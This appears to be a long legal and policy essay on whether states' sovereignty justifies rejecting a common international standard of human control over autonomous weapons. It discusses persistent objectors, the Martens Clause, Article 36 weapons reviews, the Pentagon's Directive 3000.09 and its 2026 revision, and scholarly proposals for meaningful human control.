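A better reply for a state that plans to stay outside is that a treaty among other states would still affect it. Suppose eighty countries promise to keep a defined level of human control over every attack. If an outsider then uses a loitering munition with no radio link, the strike will look like a violation even though no rule forbids it. Newspapers will judge it by the treaty, allies that have joined may hesitate to take part in the operation, and suppliers in those countries may refuse to sell components. Over time the treaty's standard may also become customary law. Under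 the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates no obligations for an outsider without its consent, but nothing prevents a treaty rule from becoming binding on outsiders as custom.

The complaint about stigma is realistic, but the requirement of consent protects a state only from obligations, not from disapproval. Austria's freedom to call a weapon unacceptable is as much a part of sovereignty as Türkiye's freedom to build it. The worry about customary law is more serious, because such law could bind states outside a treaty.

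### Custom and the persistent objector

A state that objects to a customary rule of international law while the rule is still forming, and keeps objecting, is exempt from it. Lawyers call such a state a persistent objector. The usual example is the *Fisheries* case of 1951, in which Britain argued that Norway could close off only bays up to ten miles wide. The International Court of Justice found that no such general rule existed, and added that the rule would not have bound Norway anyway, because Norway had always opposed attempts to apply it to its coast.

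To exempt a state from a rule of customary law, its objection must be clear, known to other states and maintained persistently, according to the UN International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions on the subject. The state must object before the rule has formed. Even then, the objection may not exempt it from peremptory norms, the small class of rules, such as the ban on genocide, from which no state may depart.

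Statements like Türkiye's are a good way to prepare for this, although Türkiye denied that the formulations were settled law, which is not quite the same as opposing them. A cautious foreign ministry would do both. Russia has objected for years to "meaningful human control" and to the compromise wording, so it could plausibly claim exemption from a rule built on either phrase. But its position is more awkward than Türkiye's, because it has also repeatedly told other governments that humans must keep control of these weapons. Russia would therefore have helped to create that general principle if it ever became custom.

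Large military powers may not need the exemption. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found no customary ban on using nuclear weapons, although no state had used one since 1945, treaties restricted them in Latin America and the South Pacific, and the General Assembly had repeatedly passed resolutions, by large majorities, condemning their use. States disagreed about whether the weapons had gone unused because of a legal duty or because the occasion had not arisen, and several of the resolutions had drawn many negative votes and abstentions. The Court also said that continued adherence to nuclear deterrence "hampered" the emergence of a rule.

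The American judge Stephen Schwebel made the point about power more bluntly in a dissent that LASG, a disarmament group in New Mexico, has reproduced. He wrote that the practice was that of five of the world's major powers, not of a "lone and secondary persistent objector". On this view, no rule exists when enough of the leading states practise the opposite, so those states don't need an exemption.

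The states that warn most loudly that a treaty they reject could become binding custom therefore have the least reason to worry about it. If Russia and the United States openly field weapons that fall short of a treaty standard, a court would probably hesitate to find that the standard had become general law. A small state that objects alone can at best hope for an exemption, and must keep objecting for decades to get one. This unequal protection is awkward for an argument based on sovereignty, which is supposed to belong to all states equally.

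### Whether the law already requires human control

The objection based on consent applies only if a duty of human control would be new. If the duty is part of existing law, states have already accepted it and cannot avoid it by appealing to consent.

Four governments argued about this at the online consultation of May 2025. According to Varella, the United States said that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term and not a requirement of IHL, and Austria replied that the term did not go "too far away" from existing law. Austria cited Article 57(2) of Additional Protocol I, on precautions in attack, and Rule 19 in the ICRC's study of customary law, which is headed "Control during the execution of attacks". Rule 19 requires each side to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian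 harm would be excessive.

This is the best textual argument for an existing duty, and it depends on the word "feasible". If a bus full of civilians stops beside a radar while a munition with no radio link is circling overhead, the commander cannot call the munition back. On one reading, cancellation was not feasible, so the commander broke no rule. On the other, the commander made cancellation impossible by choosing a weapon without a link, and should have to justify that choice. The second reading seems to fit the rule's purpose better, but it doesn't create a duty to keep every weapon recallable, since armies have for generations fired artillery shells and unguided rockets that cannot be recalled.

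The United States answered that no treaty or customary rule had developed in the way Austria suggested. It accepted that controlling a weapon is one means of complying with IHL, but said it is not the only one. Australia and the United Kingdom also treated control as a means of compliance rather than a separate requirement. The United Kingdom then qualified this position by saying that, to comply with IHL, people must be able to make informed judgements about using the weapon and to control its effects.

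If Britain is right that states cannot comply with the law without human control, the disagreement narrows considerably, because a duty to reach a result normally includes a duty to take the steps needed to reach it. The American position leaves more room for disagreement, because a commander might comply by other means, such as using a very reliable weapon in a nearly empty area.

Suppose a munition circles for hours while no one can intervene, then hits a radar in an empty desert. If human control is only a means of complying with other rules, the attack was lawful, provided the commander had good reason to expect this outcome. If control is a separate duty, the attack may have been unlawful even though it harmed no civilian. Human Rights Watch saw this as an advantage of a separate duty, because a commander could be criminally liable for using a weapon without meaningful control even if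 the weapon did nothing unlawful. Governments that resist such a duty presumably have the same consequence in mind.

Scholars divide along similar lines. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that IHL already implicitly requires human judgement, because people have to interpret distinction, proportionality and military necessity and apply them to a situation. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, lawyers then at the US Naval War College, argued the following year that the law might prohibit some conceivable autonomous weapons, but that others would be unlawful only if used in ways that broke the ordinary rules on attack. These positions are closer than they look, because Schmitt and Thurnher can accept that a human must apply the rules, and Asaro's argument does not by itself establish how close to the moment of attack the human must do so.

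Older treaties are another source of evidence. Human Rights Watch traced the idea of control back to a 1907 Hague convention that banned unanchored contact mines at sea unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stopped controlling them. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits anti-personnel mines that the victim sets off, but not those that a soldier detonates by remote control. Concern about uncontrollable effects also helped bring about the bans on biological and chemical weapons.

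These examples show that states have set legal standards of control before, and the 1907 rule even quantified its standard. But they weaken the claim that a general duty already exists, because states wrote each rule for a particular weapon and would hardly have needed to if the general law had covered it. The International Court of Justice reasoned this way about the General Assembly's first resolution against nuclear weapons. The Assembly had derived its conclusion from general principles, and the Court took this as a sign that no specific prohibition existed, since the Assembly could have cited one. Supporters of a new treaty on autonomous weapons face a similar difficulty, because the more urgently they call for a rule on human control, the harder it is to argue that one already exists. Mexico avoided this problem in May 2025 by saying that it would rather agree on specific new rules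 than impose a common reading of the existing ones.

The United States, Israel and Australia seem to be right that current law contains no separate duty of human control. It does contain duties that people can't perform without some control, but states have not agreed how much control those duties require. GlobaLex's *Researching the International Weapons Law* describes it as uncertain how existing rules cover autonomous weapons.

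### The Martens Clause

Some lawyers think the Martens Clause can fill the gap. Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat and jurist, proposed it at the 1899 Hague Peace Conference to break a deadlock between the great powers and smaller states over the rights of occupying armies. Under its modern version in Additional Protocol I, where no treaty applies, civilians and combatants remain protected by legal principles that come from custom, humanity and "the dictates of public conscience".

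The Martens Clause is in tension with the *Lotus* principle. According to the ICRC's commentary, quoted in Human Rights Watch's 2018 report on the clause, it prevents the assumption that anything the treaties do not explicitly prohibit is permitted. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that the clause had been effective in dealing with rapid changes in military technology.

The clause's reach depends on which of three readings is correct. On the narrow reading, it is a reminder that customary law still applies where no treaty does. Human Rights Watch objected that this makes the words about humanity and conscience redundant. Others treat those words as independent legal standards, so that a weapon that violates either is unlawful even if no other rule prohibits it. The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese took a middle position, arguing that when a rule of humanitarian law is in doubt,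 states should interpret it in line with humanity and public conscience.

Human Rights Watch argued that fully autonomous weapons fail on both counts. It said a machine feels no compassion and cannot appreciate the value of the life it takes. On public conscience, it cited opinion surveys, open letters from experts and the more than 100 states that had called for a binding instrument by July 2018.

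The argument from humanity is strong against a weapon that targets people but much weaker against one that shoots down incoming missiles, so it can't support a single rule for all autonomous weapons. The appeal to conscience has the same problem as decades of resolutions against nuclear weapons, which the International Court of Justice called "a clear sign of deep concern" in 1996 without finding a prohibition. Schmitt objected in 2013 that the Martens Clause is a failsafe for gaps in the law, and that few gaps remain now that treaties and custom regulate attacks so thoroughly. But that objection assumes the general rules on attack settle the question of human control, which governments in Geneva have disputed for years.

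Cassese's reading is probably the most useful one here. In an unclear case like the munition and the bus, it would favour the interpretation that holds the commander responsible for choosing a weapon nobody could recall. It would not create a duty of human control, and the clause sets no minimum level of control. Human Rights Watch itself concluded that states needed new law that was "both specific and strong".

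### Human control as an internal matter

If China's delegate was right in September 2026 that legal obligations are "internal affairs", the question of consent would hardly arise.

The Permanent Court dealt with a claim of this kind in 1923. In November 1921 France and the local authorities had issued decrees giving French nationality to many people born in the French protectorates of Tunis and Morocco. Britain objected because some of them were British subjects. France replied that nationality was a domestic matter, which the League of Nations had no power to consider. According to Melbourne Law School's *Advisory Opinion No. 4 (Nationality Decrees issued in Tunis and Morocco)*, the Court agreed that nationality was in principle for each state to decide. But it said that whether a matter is solely domestic is "an essentially relative question" that depends on how international relations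 develop. Once a state has accepted obligations to other states that limit its discretion, a dispute about those obligations is international.

Deciding who its nationals are is among the most clearly domestic things a state does, yet even that became an international matter when treaties with Britain were involved. Every state that fields autonomous weapons has accepted obligations about whom it may attack, so other states are entitled to ask whether it is meeting them. China could answer that those obligations concern attacks, and that human control itself is still a domestic matter because no treaty regulates it. This may be correct as a description of present law. But on the Court's reasoning, states can make human control an international matter at any time by agreeing on a rule, so its being domestic today is no argument against such an agreement.

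Defenders of sovereignty seldom quote another part of the *Lotus* judgment, where the Permanent Court of International Justice said that the "first and foremost restriction" on a state is that it may not exercise its power in another state's territory without a rule permitting it to. The Court was writing about jurisdiction, but the principle applies to warfare too. The presumption that a state is free to act is strongest when it acts at home. A loitering munition usually flies over someone else's country, and if its sensors mistake a bus for a missile launcher, the dead are usually another state's civilians. Their government did not agree to the attacker's standard of control, so an argument based on consent must consider that government's consent as well as the attacker's.

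In Article 1 common to the four Geneva Conventions, states also undertake "to respect and to ensure respect for the present Convention in all circumstances". The ICRC reads this as including a duty to use one's influence to get other states to comply. The United States rejects that broad reading. Even on the narrow reading, which covers only a party's own side, each party has promised the others that it will comply. The article refers to the Conventions, whereas most of the detailed rules on attack are in Additional Protocol I, which has a similar article but fewer parties. In *Nicaragua*, however, the International Court of Justice traced the duty to general principles of humanitarian law as well as to the Conventions.

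The nuclear weapons case offers some support for the idea that a state may be the judge of its own conduct. The International Court of Justice said it could not conclude definitively whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with the state's survival at stake. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Koroma* called this finding unsustainable on the basis of existing law. Judge Shahabuddeen, in a dissent published with the opinion (International Court of Justice, 1996), warned that the finding, read together with *Lotus*, might imply that it was "up to States to decide" whether such a use was lawful in particular circumstances. He wanted to avoid that inference, and the Court did not draw it. Even if it had, an exception for national survival would not cover the routine use of loitering munitions.

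States have accepted outside rules even for civil wars, where the claim about internal affairs sounds most natural because the government is fighting rebels on its own soil and any civilians it kills are its own. Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions sets minimum protections for people caught up in these wars. In 2001, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) amended it to cover civil wars too, though the amendment binds only states that accept it.

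## The claim that national review and national policy are enough

The second premise of the sovereignty objection is that a government that accepts every existing rule on attacks needs no new one on human control, because it already checks its weapons before fielding them and has its own policy on their use. States have put this premise into practice more than the other three, so it is possible to examine what national checks consist of.

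### How a legal weapons review works

A legal weapons review is a state's own check on whether it can use a new weapon lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires one whenever a party studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon or method of warfare. The party must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

When a country wants to buy a loitering munition that hunts radars by itself, the purchase triggers a review even if another army has used the munition for years, because it is new to the buyer. The reviewers are typically government lawyers, advised by engineers and officers. They establish what the munition does and how the forces plan to use it, and then ask whether any treaty or customary rule bans weapons of that type outright, as a CCW protocol bans blinding lasers. If none does, they apply the general rules and ask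 whether the weapon would cause unnecessary suffering and whether it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that the forces cannot aim it at a military target or cannot limit its effects. To judge whether it is indiscriminate, they need test data, for example on how often the munition mistakes a civilian airport's radar for a military one.

The reviewers can clear the munition, reject it, ask for changes, or clear it with conditions, such as a ban on using it near towns. No international body can overturn their decision.

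A legal review can change a weapon more easily before it is delivered. In an event note that UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, published for the March 2026 session in Geneva, the Stockholm research institute SIPRI places legal reviews in the procurement phase, when buyers also specify how people and machines will interact. A lawyer who wants a radio link added can still get one at that point. Once the army has taken delivery of five thousand munitions, it will be much less willing to take the same advice.

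### Russia's reading of Article 36

In its 2024 submission to the Secretary-General, the Russian Federation pointed out that Article 36 does not prescribe how to conduct a review or oblige states to publish the results or share information about them. It argued that states already regulate reviews well, so a universal mandatory procedure, especially one designed for autonomous weapons, is unnecessary.

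Russia is right about the text of Article 36, a single sentence that contains nothing on who should do the review, what evidence they need or who else may see their findings. The one qualification is that Article 84 of the same Protocol requires parties to send each other the laws and regulations they adopt to apply the Protocol. Those could include a formal review procedure, but not the finding on a particular weapon.

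This conclusion doesn't follow, because the treaty's silence on method leaves states free to choose their own but is no evidence that they have chosen good ones. Russia's claim that they have is very hard to check, since states have no duty to publish their reviews. There is no official register of states that conduct reviews. Specialists have generally estimated that about twenty or fewer of the Protocol's more than 170 parties have known procedures, and fewer still publish those procedures in full. Some governments may review weapons without disclosing it, so the real number could be higher. But national reviews can be sufficient only if most states conduct them, and the public evidence suggests that most do not.

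Article 36 also supports the sovereignty objection less than Russia implies. It lets each state choose its method of review but sets the standard, which is international law. Supporters of a minimum standard for human control are asking for roughly the same arrangement.

### The Pentagon's directive

The United States has the most developed national standard, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It replaced the original 2012 version and covers the design, testing, purchase and use of autonomous weapons throughout the US armed forces. Although the United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the directive requires a legal review when the forces buy or modify such a weapon.

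The directive's central requirement is that a weapon's design must allow the people who command and operate it to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Its three-page glossary defines terms such as "failure" and "operating state", but not "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, explains that human judgement here means a person has to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously, without manual control or a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that, contrary to a number of news reports, US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

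The parts of the directive around that phrase are more demanding. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or request further input from an operator. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status and follow clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

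The munition that circles for hours with no radio link might pass if its designers made it stop at the end of the period and stay inside the marked area. The directive treats weapons that an operator can interrupt as one kind of autonomous weapon, so it evidently allows for others. But if the munition uses AI, the department's ethical principles also apply, and these call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". A weapon that operators cannot contact would have to detect such behaviour and shut itself down. An older design that homes in on a radar signal without AI would not face this requirement, even though operators could not contact it either.

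#### Senior review, exemptions and waiver

Most autonomous weapons that apply lethal force need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

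Legal review is only one of seven things reviewers verify at each stage. Before development, for example, they check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they check that tests have shown the system is reliable enough, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

Four groups of weapons do not need this senior review:

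- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected
- supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack, and fire only at objects
- supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed craft, again only against objects
- weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, such as some kinds of jamming

The exemptions are fairly narrow, and they follow existing practice, since close-in missile defence falls into the second group. The forces must still document why a weapon qualifies and ensure that it meets the general design and legal requirements. A loitering munition whose operator approves every target loses its exemption if an autonomous mode is added. Telling a weapon to attack any tank of a certain model does not count as selecting a target, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the review by having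 the operator choose a category.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver covers only that review and its checklist. The duty to conduct a legal review and the requirement of appropriate human judgement are in other parts of the directive, so on a plain reading both still apply. But the waiver removes scrutiny by officials outside the service that wants the weapon, when the pressure to field it is greatest.

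Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the directive showed the department was serious about having policies and processes for these weapons, but called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Both judgements seem fair. The directive is much more specific than anything Russia or China has published on human control, and a government that met all of it could show its critics quite a lot. But its most important requirement depends on a word that the department interprets for itself.

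#### The 2026 revision

The 2023 text of the directive may no longer be current. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that this put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. In July Just Security, an online law and policy journal, still described the update as pending. The deadline was 3 September.

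The order's direction worried some in Congress. A week after Trump signed it, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to the defence secretary, citing the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and doubting that anyone could analyse the risks of a rewrite in 90 days (Gallego 2026). An earlier order had told the Pentagon to make AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, and there followed a dispute with the AI company Anthropic over such a term. Congress may limit what the Pentagon can change, since LawAI, a research institute, reports that the draft defence authorisation bills for 2027 include provisions on autonomous weapons policy.

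CSIS also wants the revision to cover software that picks targets and assigns weapons to them, which it argues should itself count as an autonomous weapon. The 2023 directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so targeting software can fall outside it even when it makes the most important choice. A revision could therefore tighten some parts of the policy and loosen others.

### One munition under four national definitions

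Other governments have started from different definitions, and the results diverge widely when each works out its own approach. *Keeping Control* (Kayser and Denk, 2017), a survey of European positions on autonomous weapons written for PAX, documents this divergence, although it is too old to show what those governments think today.

The Netherlands classed the radar-hunting Harpy as an autonomous weapon because it selects and attacks targets that match characteristics people have defined beforehand. A Harpy that does this is also autonomous under the American definition. Britain reserved "autonomous" for a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and called anything that follows programmed rules automated. On that basis, Britain believed that lethal autonomous weapons "do not, and may never, exist", and wanted existing highly automated weapons kept out of the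 talks. France's definition required a total absence of human supervision, with no link to the chain of command, and likewise excluded existing automatic systems.

So in 2017 a British or French minister could, in good faith, have promised never to field an autonomous weapon and then bought a Harpy without breaking the promise, but a Dutch minister could not have.

Britain has since moved closer to the language used in Geneva. Its 2022 policy on defence AI rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". This is stricter than a ban on machines that may never exist, but Britain still decides what involvement is appropriate in each context. The definition agreed in Geneva in September 2026 should reduce the confusion over terms, which is some evidence that states can resolve such differences by negotiating.

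### The case for leaving it to states

Defenders of national review argue, with good reason, that reviewers inside a defence ministry can see source code, failure rates and planned tactics, which no government would hand to a committee that included its rivals. If the main risk in a munition is how its software reacts to an unfamiliar radar, the buyer's own engineers are probably best placed to find it, since an international panel would see little more than public descriptions of the weapon.

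National policy can also change faster than a treaty. CCW parties first agreed to discuss autonomous weapons in 2013 and did not agree on a definition until 2026, while a president can order a new policy in 90 days. For a technology that changes every few months, that speed looks like a large advantage.

National law can also punish people. A military court can send a commander to prison, which no body under the CCW can do. Russia wrote in 2024 that responsibility rests with the official who assigns a weapon its mission and orders its use, and that this official should understand how the weapon works. A legislature can also apply pressure, as Gallego's letter shows.

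All of this supports having national reviews, which hardly anyone opposes. An international benchmark would also depend on them, because somebody has to apply it to actual weapons. The argument supports the sovereignty objection only if national checks make a shared standard unnecessary, and it is weaker on that point.

The argument that national policy can be revised quickly is the easiest to answer. Lawfare, an online journal on law and national security, reports that the first version of the directive ran to the end of its ten-year term in 2022, although its lack of clarity had led some leaders in the department to treat it as a barrier to autonomous weapons. The update aimed mainly to clarify the policy, without substantial changes. A government can therefore leave an unclear policy in place for a decade and then rewrite it within months. Quick revision is useful when it closes a gap,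 but it also lets a government drop a safeguard shortly before doing what the safeguard prevents. Other states can't rely on a promise that a government may withdraw at any time, so much of a treaty's value to them is that it is slow to amend.

Criminal law has a different limitation, which is that it applies after the harm, and war crimes generally require intent or something close to it. A commander who launches an approved munition in good faith has probably committed no crime if it hits a bus. In the talks that Kayser and Denk surveyed, Norway worried that there would be situations "in which no one could be held responsible". A state may still owe compensation, but that is a matter between governments, who would need some common idea of what the attacker should have done.

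### Problems that a better national review would not remove

The most obvious difficulty is that the state reviews its own weapons. In the American system, the officials who approve a weapon work for the department that wants it, and so does the deputy secretary who can waive their review. They may be conscientious, but they answer to people who will blame them much more readily for a delayed weapon than for a foreign civilian's death, and outsiders can't easily tell whether this affects their decisions. The full procedure is public, but it is hard to learn how often a weapon has failed it. The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

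States judge their own conduct under most of the law of armed conflict, so self-judgement is not enough reason to reject weapons reviews. When an army bombs a building, however, other governments can judge the result against a shared rule. To judge a complaint that an operator had too little control, they would need a shared rule on human control, and those who raise the sovereignty objection oppose writing one.

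Gallego's letter also shows why outsiders have an interest in these decisions. He warned that looser safeguards could lead to friendly fire and harm allied forces or civilians in countries that host American troops. He added that those countries might respond by restricting bases or overflight. He was arguing from American interests, but many of the people he describes have no say in an American review.

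Reviewers can assess a weapon in general more easily than any particular use of it. They can establish that a munition reliably tells military radars from civilian ones, but they cannot know that in two years a commander will send it over a district where the enemy has parked a radar beside a hospital. Article 36 requires states to determine whether a weapon's use would be prohibited in "some or all circumstances", so a thorough review should consider foreseeable kinds of use, and a state can attach conditions to its approval. But reviewers normally base their assessment on the weapon's expected use, because almost any weapon can be used unlawfully.

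The directive covers part of this gap by requiring training and doctrine. It also requires a weapon's time and area of operation to match the commander's intentions, but this restricts the weapon only as much as the commander wants. A munition that searches a city for six hours meets the requirement if the commander intended that. Switzerland said in the talks that many central rules of IHL "presume the application of evaluative decisions and value judgements". People have to make those judgements for each attack, and approving the weapon years earlier can't replace them.

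Unlike a rifle, a munition that recognises vehicles with a trained model may change after it passes review, with new software every month as the enemy changes its camouflage. The directive requires a new senior review if a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets, or the enemy's expected countermeasures, "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. The forces also have to monitor fielded systems and retest them after changes to make sure that safety features still work.

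These are sensible rules, and an international standard could borrow them. But "substantially" is hard to apply, because twenty small updates may add up to a different weapon without any one of them seeming to need a review. A Pentagon working group can advise on whether a weapon needs senior approval, but it does so when the services or agencies ask. The directive also requires AI weapons to be quick to reprogram so that engineers can correct faults. This makes the weapons safer, but it also makes their original approval go out of date sooner.

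### Austria's warning about divergence

Austria raised the international side of the problem when it warned about "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations." According to the United Nations transcript of the September 2026 preparatory meeting, Austria wanted to negotiate a protocol based on the elements the expert group had just agreed on, and argued that another mandate only to discuss the subject would settle nothing.

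The warning covers differences in both national approaches and legal interpretations. Differences in approach are mostly harmless. If one country reviews weapons through a committee and another through a single legal adviser, nobody is worse off, provided both reach sound decisions. Differences in interpretation are more serious because two states may apply the same legal rule to the same munition and reach opposite results, each convinced that it has complied. The state with the looser interpretation also gains a military option that the stricter state has given up, which puts pressure on the stricter state to loosen its own interpretation.

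Austria gave no example of divergence causing harm, and its case would be stronger with one. The sovereignty side can also reply that states may interpret a common text differently, as Türkiye did when it joined the September consensus but recorded its own reading of the word "must". Even so, a shared text at least gives states something specific to disagree about. When Britain and the Netherlands classed the Harpy differently, there was no agreed definition for either to break.

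### Sharing review practice voluntarily

Several governments that oppose a binding standard are willing to share information about national practice. Russia does not object to a voluntary exchange of best practices on reviews, as long as it protects national security and trade secrets, and India has suggested comparing how states implement the agreed elements. This would do some good because many states have no known review procedure, and a small defence ministry that wants to start one would benefit from seeing how others organise theirs.

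Secrecy is less of an obstacle than it seems if states share their review procedures and not their findings. The Pentagon cleared its whole directive for public release, including the checklists and the waiver, without revealing how any weapon works. Other governments could publish who reviews their weapons, at what stage, what questions the reviewers ask and which software changes trigger a new review.

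States could also compare their judgements without disclosing a real weapon. During the September 2026 session in Geneva, UNIDIR ran four workshops in which delegates worked through legal questions about fictional but realistic uses of autonomous weapons. Ten governments could put the same invented munition through their own review procedures and publish the results. If nine demanded a radio link or a much smaller search area and the tenth approved the munition unchanged, the results would show a disagreement that an exchange of general principles would not reveal.

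Governments with the weakest reviews have the least reason to join a voluntary exchange, and other states would have no grounds to object if a participant changed nothing. A modest further step would be to require states to publish their review procedures, while findings on particular weapons stay secret. Russia's submission rules out a universal mandatory mechanism for *conducting* reviews, and its reasons for secrecy provide little argument against publishing a procedure. A government confident in its national regulation would lose very little by letting others read it.

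## The claim that no common standard can fit every weapon and doctrine

The third premise of the sovereignty objection is that weapons, missions and armies differ too much for one standard of human control to suit them all. For example, when several missiles are flying at a warship, the crew has seconds to respond, so it switches on the defence system and lets it choose what to shoot down. Few other things move like an incoming missile, and there are usually few civilians nearby. If an operator had to approve every shot, the ship might sink. An armed drone looking for an enemy vehicle in a town has civilians all around its target, but it can often wait for a human decision. A single rule for both weapons would be either too strict for the ship to defend itself or too loose to protect the people in the town.

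Armies also decide to use force at different levels. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, describe a squad that enters a building to kill enemy fighters. A senior commander has set the rules of engagement, a local commander has authorised the mission, and each soldier may have a fraction of a second to decide whether to fire. All of these are decisions about force. An army that trusts its junior officers will leave more to them than one that keeps decisions at headquarters, so a treaty that required human control at one level would favour some armies over others.

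A vague phrase meant to cover all this would be easy to interpret selectively. The legal scholar Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, imagined three states that all endorse meaningful human control. State X has a person approve every action a weapon takes, State Y has a person watch the weapon and veto its actions, and State Z considers the original programming sufficient control. All three can claim to comply, which leaves room for the political judgements that Russia complains of. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper from the US Air Force's Air University, calls the standard "useless, and potentially harmful" without further refinement, but proposes refining it with a three-factor test and then adopting it.

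A defender of national discretion can therefore argue that any common standard will either fit some weapons badly or be too vague to apply.

### One requirement, different methods

Supporters of international limits accept much of this. In 2019 the Stockholm institute SIPRI and the ICRC had experts work through fictional but realistic uses of autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air. They varied whether civilians were present, the type of target, the sensors and how long a weapon could search. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) concluded from the exercise that probably no single combination of control measures suits every situation.

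But they also wrote that the people using any weapon must be reasonably certain what it will do in the surroundings where they use it. Users must also exercise their own judgement and intent in each attack, which means having real influence over how the weapon functions.

The ship's crew can meet this requirement without approving each shot. Boulanin and colleagues discuss this case and say that when people are too slow to supervise a weapon properly, stricter limits on its settings and surroundings have to make up for it. The crew can restrict the system to objects that behave like missiles, warn civilian ships and aircraft away, and switch it on only when an attack is likely. The drone's operators can't clear a town of its inhabitants, so they need to be more closely involved in choosing the target.

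Boulanin and colleagues also cite a formula from robotics that shows how one rule can give different answers. Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke calculated how many people it takes to run a group of robots safely:

*people needed = vehicles + payloads + 1 safety officer*

The formula requires three people for one drone with one payload and 21 for ten such drones. An army planning a swarm of hundreds would probably reject it for requiring too many people, but could hardly object that it ignores the difference between one drone and ten.

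Horowitz and Scharre, who wrote for a Washington think tank, arrived at a common requirement by looking at how soldiers already use weapons. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, and a computer guides the missile to its target. The pilot is still in control, in their view, because the pilot knows what the missile does and has enough information to judge whether the shot is lawful. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on has neither. From cases like these they derived three components of meaningful human control:

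- People make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
- Designers have built and tested the weapon, and the forces have trained its operators, so that people can control its use effectively.

In 2014, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts, asked for "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and a means of quickly aborting any attack. Horowitz and Scharre replied that commanders have lacked perfect knowledge of the target area at least since the catapult, and that some weapons, such as a thrown rock, have never been possible to call back. They wanted a less strict definition that would allow weapons already in uncontroversial use, including the supervised defensive systems that at least 30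 countries had in 2015.

This is sensible advice for getting states to agree, but it makes present practice the standard for what is acceptable. Armies used anti-personnel landmines for decades before most states banned them. Crootof points out that states can still argue about "informed", "sufficient" and "properly trained", just as they argued about "meaningful". But the new arguments are narrower and depend more on facts. An investigator can at least try to find out, for example, whether a commander knew how much civilian traffic used a road.

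In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven went further and described control without mentioning any particular method. They proposed two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons.
- **Tracing.** For whatever the system does, there must be at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what it can do and recognises their own responsibility for it.

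Suppose a commander wants to destroy tanks, but not if there are civilians beside them. A munition that responds only to the shape of a tank fails the tracking condition, even if the commander launched it seconds ago, because it will strike whether or not civilians are there. The tracing condition may fail too if the engineers never learn how the army uses the software and the commander doesn't understand how it works.

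The two conditions apply as easily to a ship as to a drone, which counters the claim that no common standard is possible. They are much less useful when another government complains, because it has no obvious way to find out whether a foreign munition responds to moral reasons. To use the conditions in a treaty, states would have to translate them into requirements that people can check, such as limits on time, area and targets.

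### A minimum standard

Crootof proposed existing humanitarian law, meaning distinction, proportionality and precautions, as a "floor" for meaningful human control. This floor does not set a minimum level of control. She would let states interpret meaningful human control in many ways, so long as no interpretation weakened those rules.

Her reason is that more control does not always protect people better. A commander might have to choose between a precision-guided munition and a piloted bomber. The bomber gives more human control because the pilot can look at the target and turn back. But the munition keeps the pilot out of danger, and if it is more accurate, it needs less explosive force and may kill fewer civilians. Under a rule that always favored human control, the commander would still have to use the bomber.

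Crootof thinks a ban on weapons that nobody can meaningfully control could usefully join two older bans, on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature and on those that cause unnecessary suffering. She therefore stops short of the conclusion a defender of national discretion could draw, that existing law is the only standard anyone needs. The two older bans are also vague. Campaigners once argued that all anti-personnel mines were inherently indiscriminate, and the United States replied that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, were not. The rule was clear about extreme cases and left room for honest disagreement about the rest. Crootof thinks such vagueness can help, because states often find it easier to agree on a principle first and work out its meaning later.

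The history of mines only partly supports her argument, since the vague rule never settled the dispute over smart mines. In 1997 most states adopted a specific ban on anti-personnel mines, but the United States did not join. A general principle may be enough to rule out the worst weapons, but states have needed more specific rules for the cases they disagree about.

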